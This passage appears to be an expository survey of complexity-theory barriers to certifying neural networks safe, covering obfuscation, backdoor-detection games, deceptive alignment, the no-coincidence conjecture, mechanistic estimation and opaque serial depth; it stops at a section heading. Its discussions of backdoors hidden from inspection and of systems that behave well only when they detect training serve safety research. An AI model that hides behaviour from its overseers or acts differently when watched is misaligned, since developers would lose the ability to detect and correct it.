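An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs to make them unintelligible without changing the functions they compute. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) studied a very strong version, in which anything you can efficiently work out from the rewritten code you could also work out by seeing only the program's outputs on inputs of your choice. They proved that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs.

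The simplest case uses two programs that share two secret strings, α and β. The first outputs β on the input α and 0 on every other input. The second takes a program as input, runs it on α and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has code for both, however garbled, can run the second on the first and get 1. If we replace the first program with one that always outputs 0, the second outputs 0. Someone who can only query the programs would have to guess α to notice the replacement, and if α has 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

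Barak and colleagues extended the result to single circuits and, if factoring is hard, to circuits in TC0. So there are facts that an inspector can always learn from a circuit's code but not from queries. They also constructed an oracle relative to which circuit obfuscators exist, so the result for single circuits does not relativize.

They proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

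Obfuscation doesn't guarantee what the premise needs, because an obfuscator only has to preserve the function. We could pad the two fan controllers, the lookup table and the loop, to the same size and obfuscate both, so that G produces obfuscated tables and B produces obfuscated loops. But an obfuscated loop may no longer be a search. For example, Barak and colleagues describe an extremely slow obfuscator that outputs the alphabetically first circuit of the given size that computes the function. It turns the table and the loop into the same circuit, so B's output would contain a search only if G's did too.

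Efficient obfuscators can't remove every difference in this way. *Amplifying Randomized Encodings & Applications* (2025) proves that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level, a test with unlimited computing power could still distinguish the obfuscated versions of some equivalent circuits. But nobody has shown that the remaining differences reveal whether a circuit is searching.

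Some definitions avoid this problem, including the one sketched earlier, which counts a search only if the circuit's output depends on the search's result. A dormant search therefore counts only if some input activates it, which is a fact about behaviour. As Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) recount in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, cryptographers have proved that someone who builds a network can hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will reveal. Under this definition, the premise therefore holds for some deliberately built circuits, given standard cryptographic assumptions, but this doesn't show that it holds for circuits produced by ordinary training.

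### Does looking inside a circuit help?

Barak and colleagues also asked whether Rice's theorem has a counterpart for circuits and efficient algorithms. A literal translation fails because anyone can decide whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input by running it once. That test doesn't require reading the circuit's code, so they conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a behavioural property from a circuit's code, another efficient algorithm can decide it from queries and an upper bound on the circuit's size. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) calls this the Black-Box Hypothesis.

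If the hypothesis is true, any behavioural property of arbitrary circuits that can be tested efficiently with access to the weights can also be tested efficiently by queries alone. It would also imply that P ≠ NP. Deciding by queries alone whether a circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1 takes about 2ⁿ queries, so under the hypothesis no efficient algorithm could decide it from the code either. Barak and colleagues showed that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then a broader version of the hypothesis, in which the algorithm only has to be right on certain circuits, is false.

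Disproving the original hypothesis seems hard too. Suppose a fast algorithm could read a circuit and decide whether the number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is odd. This property would be a counterexample, because deciding it by queries takes exponentially many of them. We could then decide as follows whether any circuit C ever outputs 1:

1. Use a standard randomized method to turn C into a short list of circuits. If C never outputs 1, neither does any circuit on the list. If C does, there is a good chance that some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input.
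2. Run the fast algorithm on each circuit. If it ever answers "odd", C outputs 1 on some input. If C never outputs 1, it always answers "even", because zero is even.

Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this to any property for which some function f meets two conditions. The function must have a circuit of size 2^o(n), and there must be at least 2^Ω(n) inputs where changing f's output on that input alone changes whether f has the property. They combine f with the circuits on the list and check whether the answer changes. A counterexample of this kind would give circuits of size 2^o(n) that decide whether a given circuit with n inputs and up to 2^o(n) gates ever outputs 1.

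In 2017 this would have contradicted a version of the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, which weakens the argument a little. But their 3-SAT algorithms give this running time only for circuits whose size is not much more than linear, so a counterexample would still be a major advance. Researchers also still assume similar conjectures. For example, *Fine-Grained Complexity via Quantum Natural Proofs* (2025) assumes one about quantum algorithms.

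For some simple kinds of circuit, looking inside clearly helps. A read-once branching program is a flow chart that checks each input bit at most once. It is easy to find out whether the program ever outputs 1 by looking for a path from the start of the chart to a 1. Finding this out with queries alone could take exponentially long.

*Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) proves the hypothesis for weak inspectors by showing that an AC0 circuit cannot decide any nontrivial behavioural property of general circuits. Let C₁ be a circuit that has the property and C₀ one that lacks it. Each string y can be turned into a circuit that contains y as constants, computes the parity of y, and then behaves like C₁ if the parity is 1 and like C₀ if it is 0. Writing this circuit only requires copying y into fixed places, so an AC0 inspector that recognised the property could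 be used to compute parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

The same trick gives a small version of the safety barrier. Let C₁ contain an unwanted search and let C₀ always output 0. Under the sketched definition, the combined circuit contains unwanted internal optimization exactly when the parity of y is 1. AC0 circuits can't guess the parity of random bits noticeably better than chance. An AC0 test that never certifies an optimizing circuit therefore certifies only a negligible share of the harmless ones. This result needs no cryptographic assumption, but the tester is very weak, since an ordinary program could compute the parity of y.

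### Telling mechanisms apart

The published idea closest to the premise is a conjecture in the opposite direction, that an efficient test can always tell sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses this conjecture for models that can produce the same output for two very different reasons. For example, a model might predict that cameras will show smiling people because the people will be happy, or because somebody will have tampered with the cameras.

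The post's hardest example is Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so does the composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, whatever a is. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all happen to divide 560.

A better test does show that 561 is not prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves the remainder 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, then of the numbers from 1 to 560, only 1 and 560 would have squares that leave the remainder 1. But people had Fermat's test for a long time before they found tests like this in the 1970s. Similarly, training might find a mechanism even if nobody can find a test that distinguishes it from another.

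The post's author knew of no case with two clearly different mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. This is weak evidence against the premise, because counterexamples are hard to recognise without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". The post gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and sufficient to rule out undetected tampering.

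### Which circuits can a defender protect?

Christiano and colleagues replace internal optimization with a backdoor and ask when a defender can detect the trigger as the model receives it. They define a game for a class of functions with outputs 0 and 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function from the class.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger.
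3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the class. It must differ from the clean one on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, the clean and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could only guess.

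A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is small compared with 1/VC, but not otherwise. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the function class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee therefore holds only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in a billion inputs.

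The defender wins by learning a new function from the suspect one. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender labels 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function, and with probability at least 80%, none of these labels is altered. If they are all unaltered, a known method predicts the label of the suspect input with an error rate of at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the suspect function gives the input a different label from the majority. The procedure fails with probability about 0.15%, but in general it takes exponential time.

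If a fast algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the class also has a fast defence. Some classes have a fast defence but no such learning algorithm, at least when programs can consult a random oracle. The table lists the main results.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently learnable class | Yes | Theorem |
| Polynomial-size decision trees, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in the time it takes to run one tree | Theorem |
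| Polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth | Unknown | Open question |
| All polynomial-size circuits | No, hardly better than guessing | Theorem, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The open case matters for language models because circuits of logarithmic depth can compute everything in TC0. The negative result for general circuits therefore doesn't establish whether an efficient defender could protect a single forward pass of a transformer.

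Decision trees show what a defender can gain from reading a function's structure. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random input reaches a leaf deeper than 20 is therefore below 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the clean tree and at depth b in the altered tree. Any input that agrees with the trigger on the bits checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a 2^−(a+b) share of all inputs. If the attacker may change the output on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, a + b must exceed 40. Because the trigger is random, a is almost certainly at most 20, so b is more than 20. The defender only has to reject any input that reaches a leaf deeper than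 20.

Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and have few examples of them. Looking for gates that receive unlikely combinations of inputs would not catch every backdoor in a formula. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is almost never active, so a defence might have to rewrite formulas first.

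### Where the analogy fails

The safety test is given a circuit instead of a truth table, which can help a lot, as it does with decision trees. The Black-Box Hypothesis also doesn't cover structural properties of the circuit, because it concerns only behaviour. But the safety test must run in much less time, since 2^O(n) steps are far too many for a network with 1,000 input bits.

Training also differs from the negative result for general circuits, in which an attacker deliberately chooses secrets and obfuscates the circuit. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense. Developers also have the training data and a record of the whole training process. Even in the negative result, a defender with the attacker's original key could easily detect the trigger.

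In other respects, training may be harder to defend against than the attacker in the game. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only when it detects cues that it is in training. The inputs on which such a system misbehaves need not be random, so the positive results may not carry over. The researchers also distrust defences that learn a new function, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive system.

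The most important difference is probably that developers can choose their circuits. A complexity theorist who wants to prove that satisfiability is hard can't switch to a more convenient function, but a developer can reject a network that fails the test and train another. If 1% of networks pass, this takes about 100 training runs, which would be very expensive for a large model. It would be better to train networks to pass. Programmers do something similar when they write programs to satisfy a type checker that rejects some correct programs.

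The barrier argument limits the share of circuits from G that the test certifies, not the share from a source designed for certification. Training against an imperfect detector can produce a network that evades it, but this test never certifies an optimizing circuit, so training against it cannot produce one that passes. Certifiable networks might perform worse, though nobody knows by how much.

Developers may not need to detect a problem to remove it. Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues developed defences that correct a possibly backdoored model's answers without determining whether it has a backdoor. Efficient versions of these defences exist for functions that are close to linear or polynomial.

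### Certificates and super-bits

The argument also assumes that the test receives only the circuit, but a developer could also supply a certificate, such as a proof that can be checked quickly. A test that accepts whenever a convincing certificate exists is called nondeterministic, and is far more powerful than an ordinary efficient test. Ball and Crawford-Kahrl point out in *How to Use Nondeterminism in Cryptography* that such a test trivially breaks almost any cryptographic scheme, because it can guess the key.

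Obfuscated circuits can have certificates too. Suppose a developer obfuscates a harmless circuit using some random bits. The original circuit and those bits form a certificate, because the checker can rerun the obfuscator and confirm that it produces the same obfuscated circuit. Since the obfuscator preserves the function, this proves that the obfuscated circuit behaves exactly like the original. It does not show whether the obfuscated circuit contains a search.

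In 1997 Steven Rudich extended the natural proofs barrier to tests of this kind. He wanted to cover lower bound proofs that contain short witnesses of a function's hardness but no fast way to find them. If a generator stretches a 100-bit seed into 101 bits, the seed is a certificate that the resulting string came from the generator. But at least half of all 101-bit strings can't come from the generator, and a certificate for one of those has to rule out all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds.

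Rudich called a generator super-bits if certificates don't help to recognise truly random strings. *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness* (Tzameret and Zhang, 2023) defines this to mean that, for seed length n and some constant ε > 0, no nondeterministic circuit of size s < 2^(n^ε) accepts random strings with probability at least 1/s higher than it accepts the generator's outputs. If super-bits exist, nondeterministic circuits of quasi-polynomial size cannot decide any large property that is useful against P/poly.

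This assumption is stronger than the one the original barrier needs, because a generator that resists nondeterministic tests also resists ordinary ones. It has less support, too. Rudich proposed a candidate generator based on the subset sum problem, and in 2023 Tzameret and Zhang knew of no other.

For safety, a weaker variant called demi-bits fits better. A test breaks demi-bits only if it accepts a fair share of random strings and never accepts an output of the generator, just as the safety test must never certify an optimizing circuit. No one yet knows whether demi-bits are enough for Rudich's barrier. Tzameret and Zhang took a first step by showing how to turn a generator that adds one bit into one that adds nᶜ bits, for any c below 1, but the barrier needs pseudorandom functions, whose truth tables are exponentially long.

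Generators with more stretch would rule out short certificates for some true statements about circuits. Ren, Wang and Zhong (2025), in *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits*, assume that demi-bits exist that stretch n bits to 10n. Under this assumption, they prove that for every proof system there are circuits with more output bits than input bits for which no true statement of the form "this circuit never outputs y" has a short proof in that system. For each such circuit, at least half of the statements of this form are true.

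Each statement is that some formula has no satisfying input, so the recipe from the previous section turns it into a claim that a ReLU network never produces a forbidden output. Under this assumption, every proof system therefore has a family of networks where at least half are safe but no safe one has a short safety proof in that system. NP ≠ coNP implies only that some safe networks have no short proof.

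This is a conditional theorem about the outputs of specially constructed networks, not about internal optimization. The family of networks may depend on the proof system, so a developer might certify the same networks in a stronger system. Jan Krajíček conjectures that a single generator is hard for every proof system, which would rule out certifying the corresponding networks by moving to a stronger one.

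## Must a circuit with a striking property have a short explanation?

If demi-bits exist, many true statements about circuits have no short proof in any given system. But people can often explain why something is true without being able to prove it, and such explanations might be short even when no short proof exists.

Nobody has proved that 3 makes up 10% of the decimal digits of π, but mathematicians believe it and would be astonished if the share were 11%. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes how the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains this belief with an informal principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Nobody knows of a reason for 3 to appear more often than other digits in π, so it probably doesn't.

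Some apparent coincidences turn out to have an explanation. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave the remainder 3 when divided by 4 and 11 leave the remainder 1. The first group stays ahead most of the time as we raise the limit. Roughly, this is because the two groups balance only if we also count the squares of primes, with a smaller weight, and the square of every odd prime leaves the remainder 1.

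### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center makes the principle precise by restricting it to reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. A circuit C reads and outputs 3n bits. It has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

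The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and a string π, such that:

- For every C with the property, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

A random circuit here has n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n wires at random among n gates, and each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits.

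For a random permutation of all 3n-bit strings, the property would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that they all miss is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

When n is 10, about a million inputs each have a 1/1,024 chance of a hit, so we expect 1,024 hits. The probability of no hits is e^(−1024), or about 10^(−445).

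Even this doesn't exclude luck, because there are more than 10^6,000 circuits of the suggested size for n = 10, and some of them would probably have the property by chance. But when n is 20, the probability is about 10^(−455,000) and there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits. We would not expect any of them to have the property by chance, so any that do presumably have some structure that explains it. According to the conjecture, a short string can always point to such structure.

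### Why NP need not equal coNP

Deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard. Given an ordinary circuit F with n inputs, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit blocks x, y and z. It leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z unless F(x) = 1. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when F(x) = 1, so the reversible circuit has the property exactly when F never outputs 1.

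If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, π would be a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which its proponents believe is false. The 99% condition is much weaker. V can accept every circuit of the form just described, whether or not F ever outputs 1, because random circuits almost never leave two thirds of their wires unchanged.

One possible verifier V accepts π if π is a program that is at least ten bits shorter than the description of C and prints that description within a fixed polynomial time. There are too few programs this short to print even 1% of all circuits, so the second condition holds automatically. The first holds if every circuit with the property has such a program. Without the time limit, every circuit with the property would have one for all large n, because these circuits are so rare that a program could list them all and pick out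 the right one by its number. But making the list takes exponential time, and nobody knows whether a program that meets the time limit always exists.

### How random are random reversible circuits?

The conjecture relies on random reversible circuits behaving roughly like random permutations. If more than 1% of random circuits had the property, V could not accept all of those and still reject 99% of random circuits. Fairly weak randomness is enough to keep the share below 1%. If the outputs for any two inputs are close enough to independent, a standard inequality limits the share to about 2⁻ⁿ.

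The first version of the conjecture failed this test. It concerned ordinary circuits with one output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. But many natural kinds of deep random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so the property isn't surprising. V could also try a few random inputs, without an explanation. Reversible circuits can't collapse to a constant, although the choice of gates still matters. A Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1, leaves three zeros unchanged. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore maps all zeros to all zeros and never has the property used in the reversible version, so V could reject every circuit.

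### Reasons for doubt

The proponents acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One objection is that some mathematical facts seem to have no explanation shorter than checking every case. For example, there may be no short explanation for why a particular program stops after exactly 100 steps. The proponents reply that such facts are not very surprising, since some programs have to stop after 100 steps, whereas we would not expect any large circuit to have property P by chance.

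This is a good reason to think that circuits with the property are not typical, but a much weaker reason to think that a short string can always reveal what is unusual about them. When the researchers sampled small reversible circuits with the property, the structure responsible was obvious, but structure is hard to hide in a small circuit.

Obfuscation does not immediately give a counterexample, because the original circuit and the obfuscator's random bits can serve as π, just as they can as a certificate. The same applies to any single efficient recipe that produces only circuits with the property. A counterexample would have to include circuits that no such recipe produces, which may be why one is hard to find.

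The Alignment Research Center expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

### What the answer would mean for safety certificates

Suppose inputs ending in n zeros are dangerous situations and outputs ending in n zeros are catastrophes. The property is then a safety claim, and the conjecture implies that every safe circuit has a short explanation that V accepts.

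However, V's acceptance would not prove that a circuit is safe. V may accept unsafe circuits as long as they are rare among random circuits, and trained networks are not random. The conjecture also provides no method for finding π. So even if it is true, it would not give developers certificates, though it would support the hope that safe behaviour always has an explanation.

If the conjecture is false, then for every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits, some circuits have the property but no short explanation that the verifier accepts. The researchers say a refutation might make them lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change their research direction. But a few exceptional circuits at infinitely many sizes would refute the conjecture, and training might never produce circuits like them.

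### A version for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose replacing reversible circuits with randomly initialized neural networks, which are closer to the systems we want to understand. They first had to find out which random networks behave like random functions.

The answer depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, the correlation between a neuron's values on two different inputs depends only on the correlation in the previous layer. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61, then 0.68, and approaches 1, so a deep network responds almost identically to all inputs. If we subtract 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU's output, the correlation instead falls from 0.5 to 0.43, then 0.36, and approaches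 0.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation decays to 0 exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to 0 over standard Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ordinary ReLU does not. The proof uses a wide-network approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width.

Their version of the conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. The rest of the conjecture is unchanged.

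As stated, this property isn't rare. When n is 10, there are 1,024 inputs, and each has a 1/1,024 chance of making all ten outputs negative. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input, and so would have the property. No verifier could then accept all of those networks and still reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would fix this. With five outputs, we would expect 32 inputs to make them all negative, and the probability that no input does so would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

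Random reversible circuits still have an advantage over networks of practical width. Researchers have proved that the dependence between the circuits' outputs is exponentially small, but for the networks they have proved only that it is polynomially small. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### From proofs to estimates

V is meant to check heuristic arguments, which make an outcome plausible without proving it. Many start by assuming independence unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Consider a circuit that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each half is true for a quarter of inputs, so if we treat the halves as independent, the circuit should output 1 for 1/16 of inputs. The correct share is 1/8, because both halves use x₂. Pointing out this shared input corrects the estimate.

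The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this idea into a research goal called the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that takes in:

- the network's weights θ;
- an explanation π of the network's structure, about as long as θ or shorter;
- a context c, which fixes part of the network's input;
- a tolerance ε.

It returns an estimate of the network's average output over the rest of the input, x. It may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, and must be at least as accurate as averaging the outputs of those runs. That is, its squared error, averaged over random contexts, must be at most ε² times the average variance of the output. The context keeps π from simply containing the answer, because a short π can't list the answers for exponentially many contexts.

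The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term with no formal definition, which means that it works out its answer from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, gives the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the structure of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return only 100/2ⁿ unless π explained why the other outputs should also be 1.

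Such a cautious estimator may still be able to compete with sampling if it is given π. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time according to a simple heuristic argument, but does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The argument for the principle is that such a discrepancy must have a cause. If it comes from gates that share inputs, π can identify those gates. If the output depends on only ten of the bits, π can list them, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations.

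Structure can also make rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with probability one in a million. We would need to sample about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe, but we could roughly estimate the three failure probabilities with about three million runs and multiply them.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so in a stronger version of the principle, a second algorithm tracks the training process and builds the explanation π as the network learns, taking about as long as training does. π could be as incomprehensible to people as the weights. No one has to define internal optimization, because the estimate concerns only how often the network does something catastrophic.

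### Results for random networks

The best results so far are for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any input. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights are random but known to the estimator. The method goes through the network layer by layer:

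1. Compute the means and covariances of the weighted sums in the layer. For example, the sum 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.
2. Work out how the activation function changes them. The average of ReLU for a Gaussian value with mean 0 and variance 1 is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.
3. Repeat for each layer, and return the means of the final outputs.

After the first layer, the values are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the algorithm also tracks higher-order cumulants, statistics that measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. In a wide random network, these cumulants are small because each neuron adds up many small contributions. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

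Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² for a squared error of order ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, when ε² is at most of order 1/n². In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

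The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test, the algorithm estimated the probability that a value in the last hidden layer of a four-layer network exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities around one in 570,000, that many samples would almost always include no such event, whereas the algorithm's typical error was below 30%.

Related methods work for other random problems. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports algorithms for estimating how many inputs satisfy a random 3-SAT formula and how much of a sphere lies in the intersection of random half-spaces. These algorithms roughly match sampling, up to logarithmic factors, while the paper's algorithm for the permanents of random 0–1 matrices falls further short of matching it.

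### Trained networks and other obstacles

None of these results covers a fully trained network. Training can make particular high-order correlations important, but the algorithm for random networks tracks only low-order ones. The Alignment Research Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is a way to update π as training proceeds, one update at a time. In 2025 the Center's researchers had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights.

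Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, while sampling error does not grow with depth. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve the method and says good estimates for trained networks are hard to get even for tiny models. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the contest moved from 8 layers to 32 in June and kept the width at 256.

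The personal overview lists several further gaps. The researchers do not fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimator must use advice about structure. They have spent little time on real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which have no simple mathematical description. They would also like to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this into a precise conjecture.

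The researchers also hope to get around obfuscation by watching training, because an explanation built up as training proceeds might record each piece of structure before it becomes hard to see in the finished weights. This is plausible, but it depends on the inductive step, which nobody has found yet.

### What an estimate can and cannot assure

An estimate can be useful where no short proof exists. The compact proofs for small transformers had to assume that small errors combined in the worst possible way. An estimator can instead assume that unrelated errors mostly cancel, and revise that assumption if π gives a reason to. It can also estimate a failure rate too low to measure by testing.

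But the accuracy that the matching sampling principle requires is not enough for rare catastrophes. Suppose the true probability is one in a billion and the estimator may take as long as a million runs. Sampling has a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times the probability itself, so an estimator that always outputs zero would be more accurate. For safety, an estimator would have to be much more accurate than sampling. The researchers expect this to be possible for trained networks because those networks have so much structure, but so far they have shown it only for random ones.

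A correct proof also applies to the particular network it describes, however that network came about, and a checker doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. An estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only on average over random networks or training runs, so it can be far off for a few of them. The estimator also can't generally check that π is right. In the example with three failures, suppose π implies that the failures are independent, but the network has learned to make them happen together. The estimate would be 10⁻¹⁸, while the true probability would be 10⁻⁶.

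## Can limits on size, depth or training rule out internal optimization?

A safety proof can be correct without examining the trained network. It could show that no network of that size or depth can run a search, that the training procedure rarely produces a network that does, or that most circuits don't contain a search. People often call such arguments non-constructive, but the word has two meanings with different consequences for safety.

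### Two meanings of "non-constructive"

In ordinary mathematics, a proof is non-constructive if it shows that something exists or is absent without exhibiting a witness. In the theory of natural proofs, an argument is non-constructive if no algorithm can test its key property from a function's truth table in time 2^O(n).

The proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity uses a random choice to show that some way of fixing most of the inputs makes a small circuit constant, without identifying one. The proof is non-constructive only in this ordinary sense, because the property it relies on can be tested quickly.

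Brute force, by contrast, gives a witness against every circuit but takes too long. We could prove that a function needs more than n² gates by going through all smaller circuits and recording an input on which each one is wrong. There are roughly 2^(n² log n) of these circuits, so this takes far longer than 2^O(n). Shannon's counting argument is non-constructive in both senses, since it gives neither witnesses nor a procedure that runs in 2^O(n) time.

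An argument can avoid the natural proofs barrier by using a property that has no fast test. But then nobody can check directly whether a trained network has the property, so the argument must apply to the network for some other reason, such as its size or how it was trained.

### How much fits in one forward pass?

Showing that a network lacks the resources for a search requires an upper bound on the network's resources and a lower bound on what the search needs. Good upper bounds are known.

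Earlier proofs that constant-depth transformers are in TC0 assumed numbers with about log n bits, so more precise arithmetic might have made transformers more powerful. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that these transformers stay in TC0 even when numbers have polynomially many bits. The result also covers transformers that compute with exact real numbers, as long as their output stays at least 2^−poly(n) from the decision threshold.

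If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most complexity theorists believe, no constant-depth transformer can evaluate all Boolean formulas like (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) in one pass, however it was trained. This is because evaluating such formulas is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve using gates with at most two inputs.

For a network of fixed size, we need numerical bounds. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no interpretable intermediate step, such as a word of generated text. It takes the minimum of this length over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function. Adding up 4,096 numbers counts as 12 operations, because we can add them in pairs,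 then keep adding the results in pairs. The paper's hand-calculated upper bounds are 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

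A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width adds only 240. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

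Other architectures can be far deeper. If the 60-layer model fed its internal activations back into itself 1,000 times instead of writing text, its depth would be about 4.9 million.

The result can also depend on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several steps. Its depth is at most 23,571 if the information passed between steps is interpretable, and at most 608,016 if it isn't. To make the measure usable before training, Sheffield and colleagues count generated text as interpretable if the model was first trained to imitate human-readable material and then continued to use the same tokens. The text still counts if later training makes it unreadable, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning.

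### Generated text removes the limit

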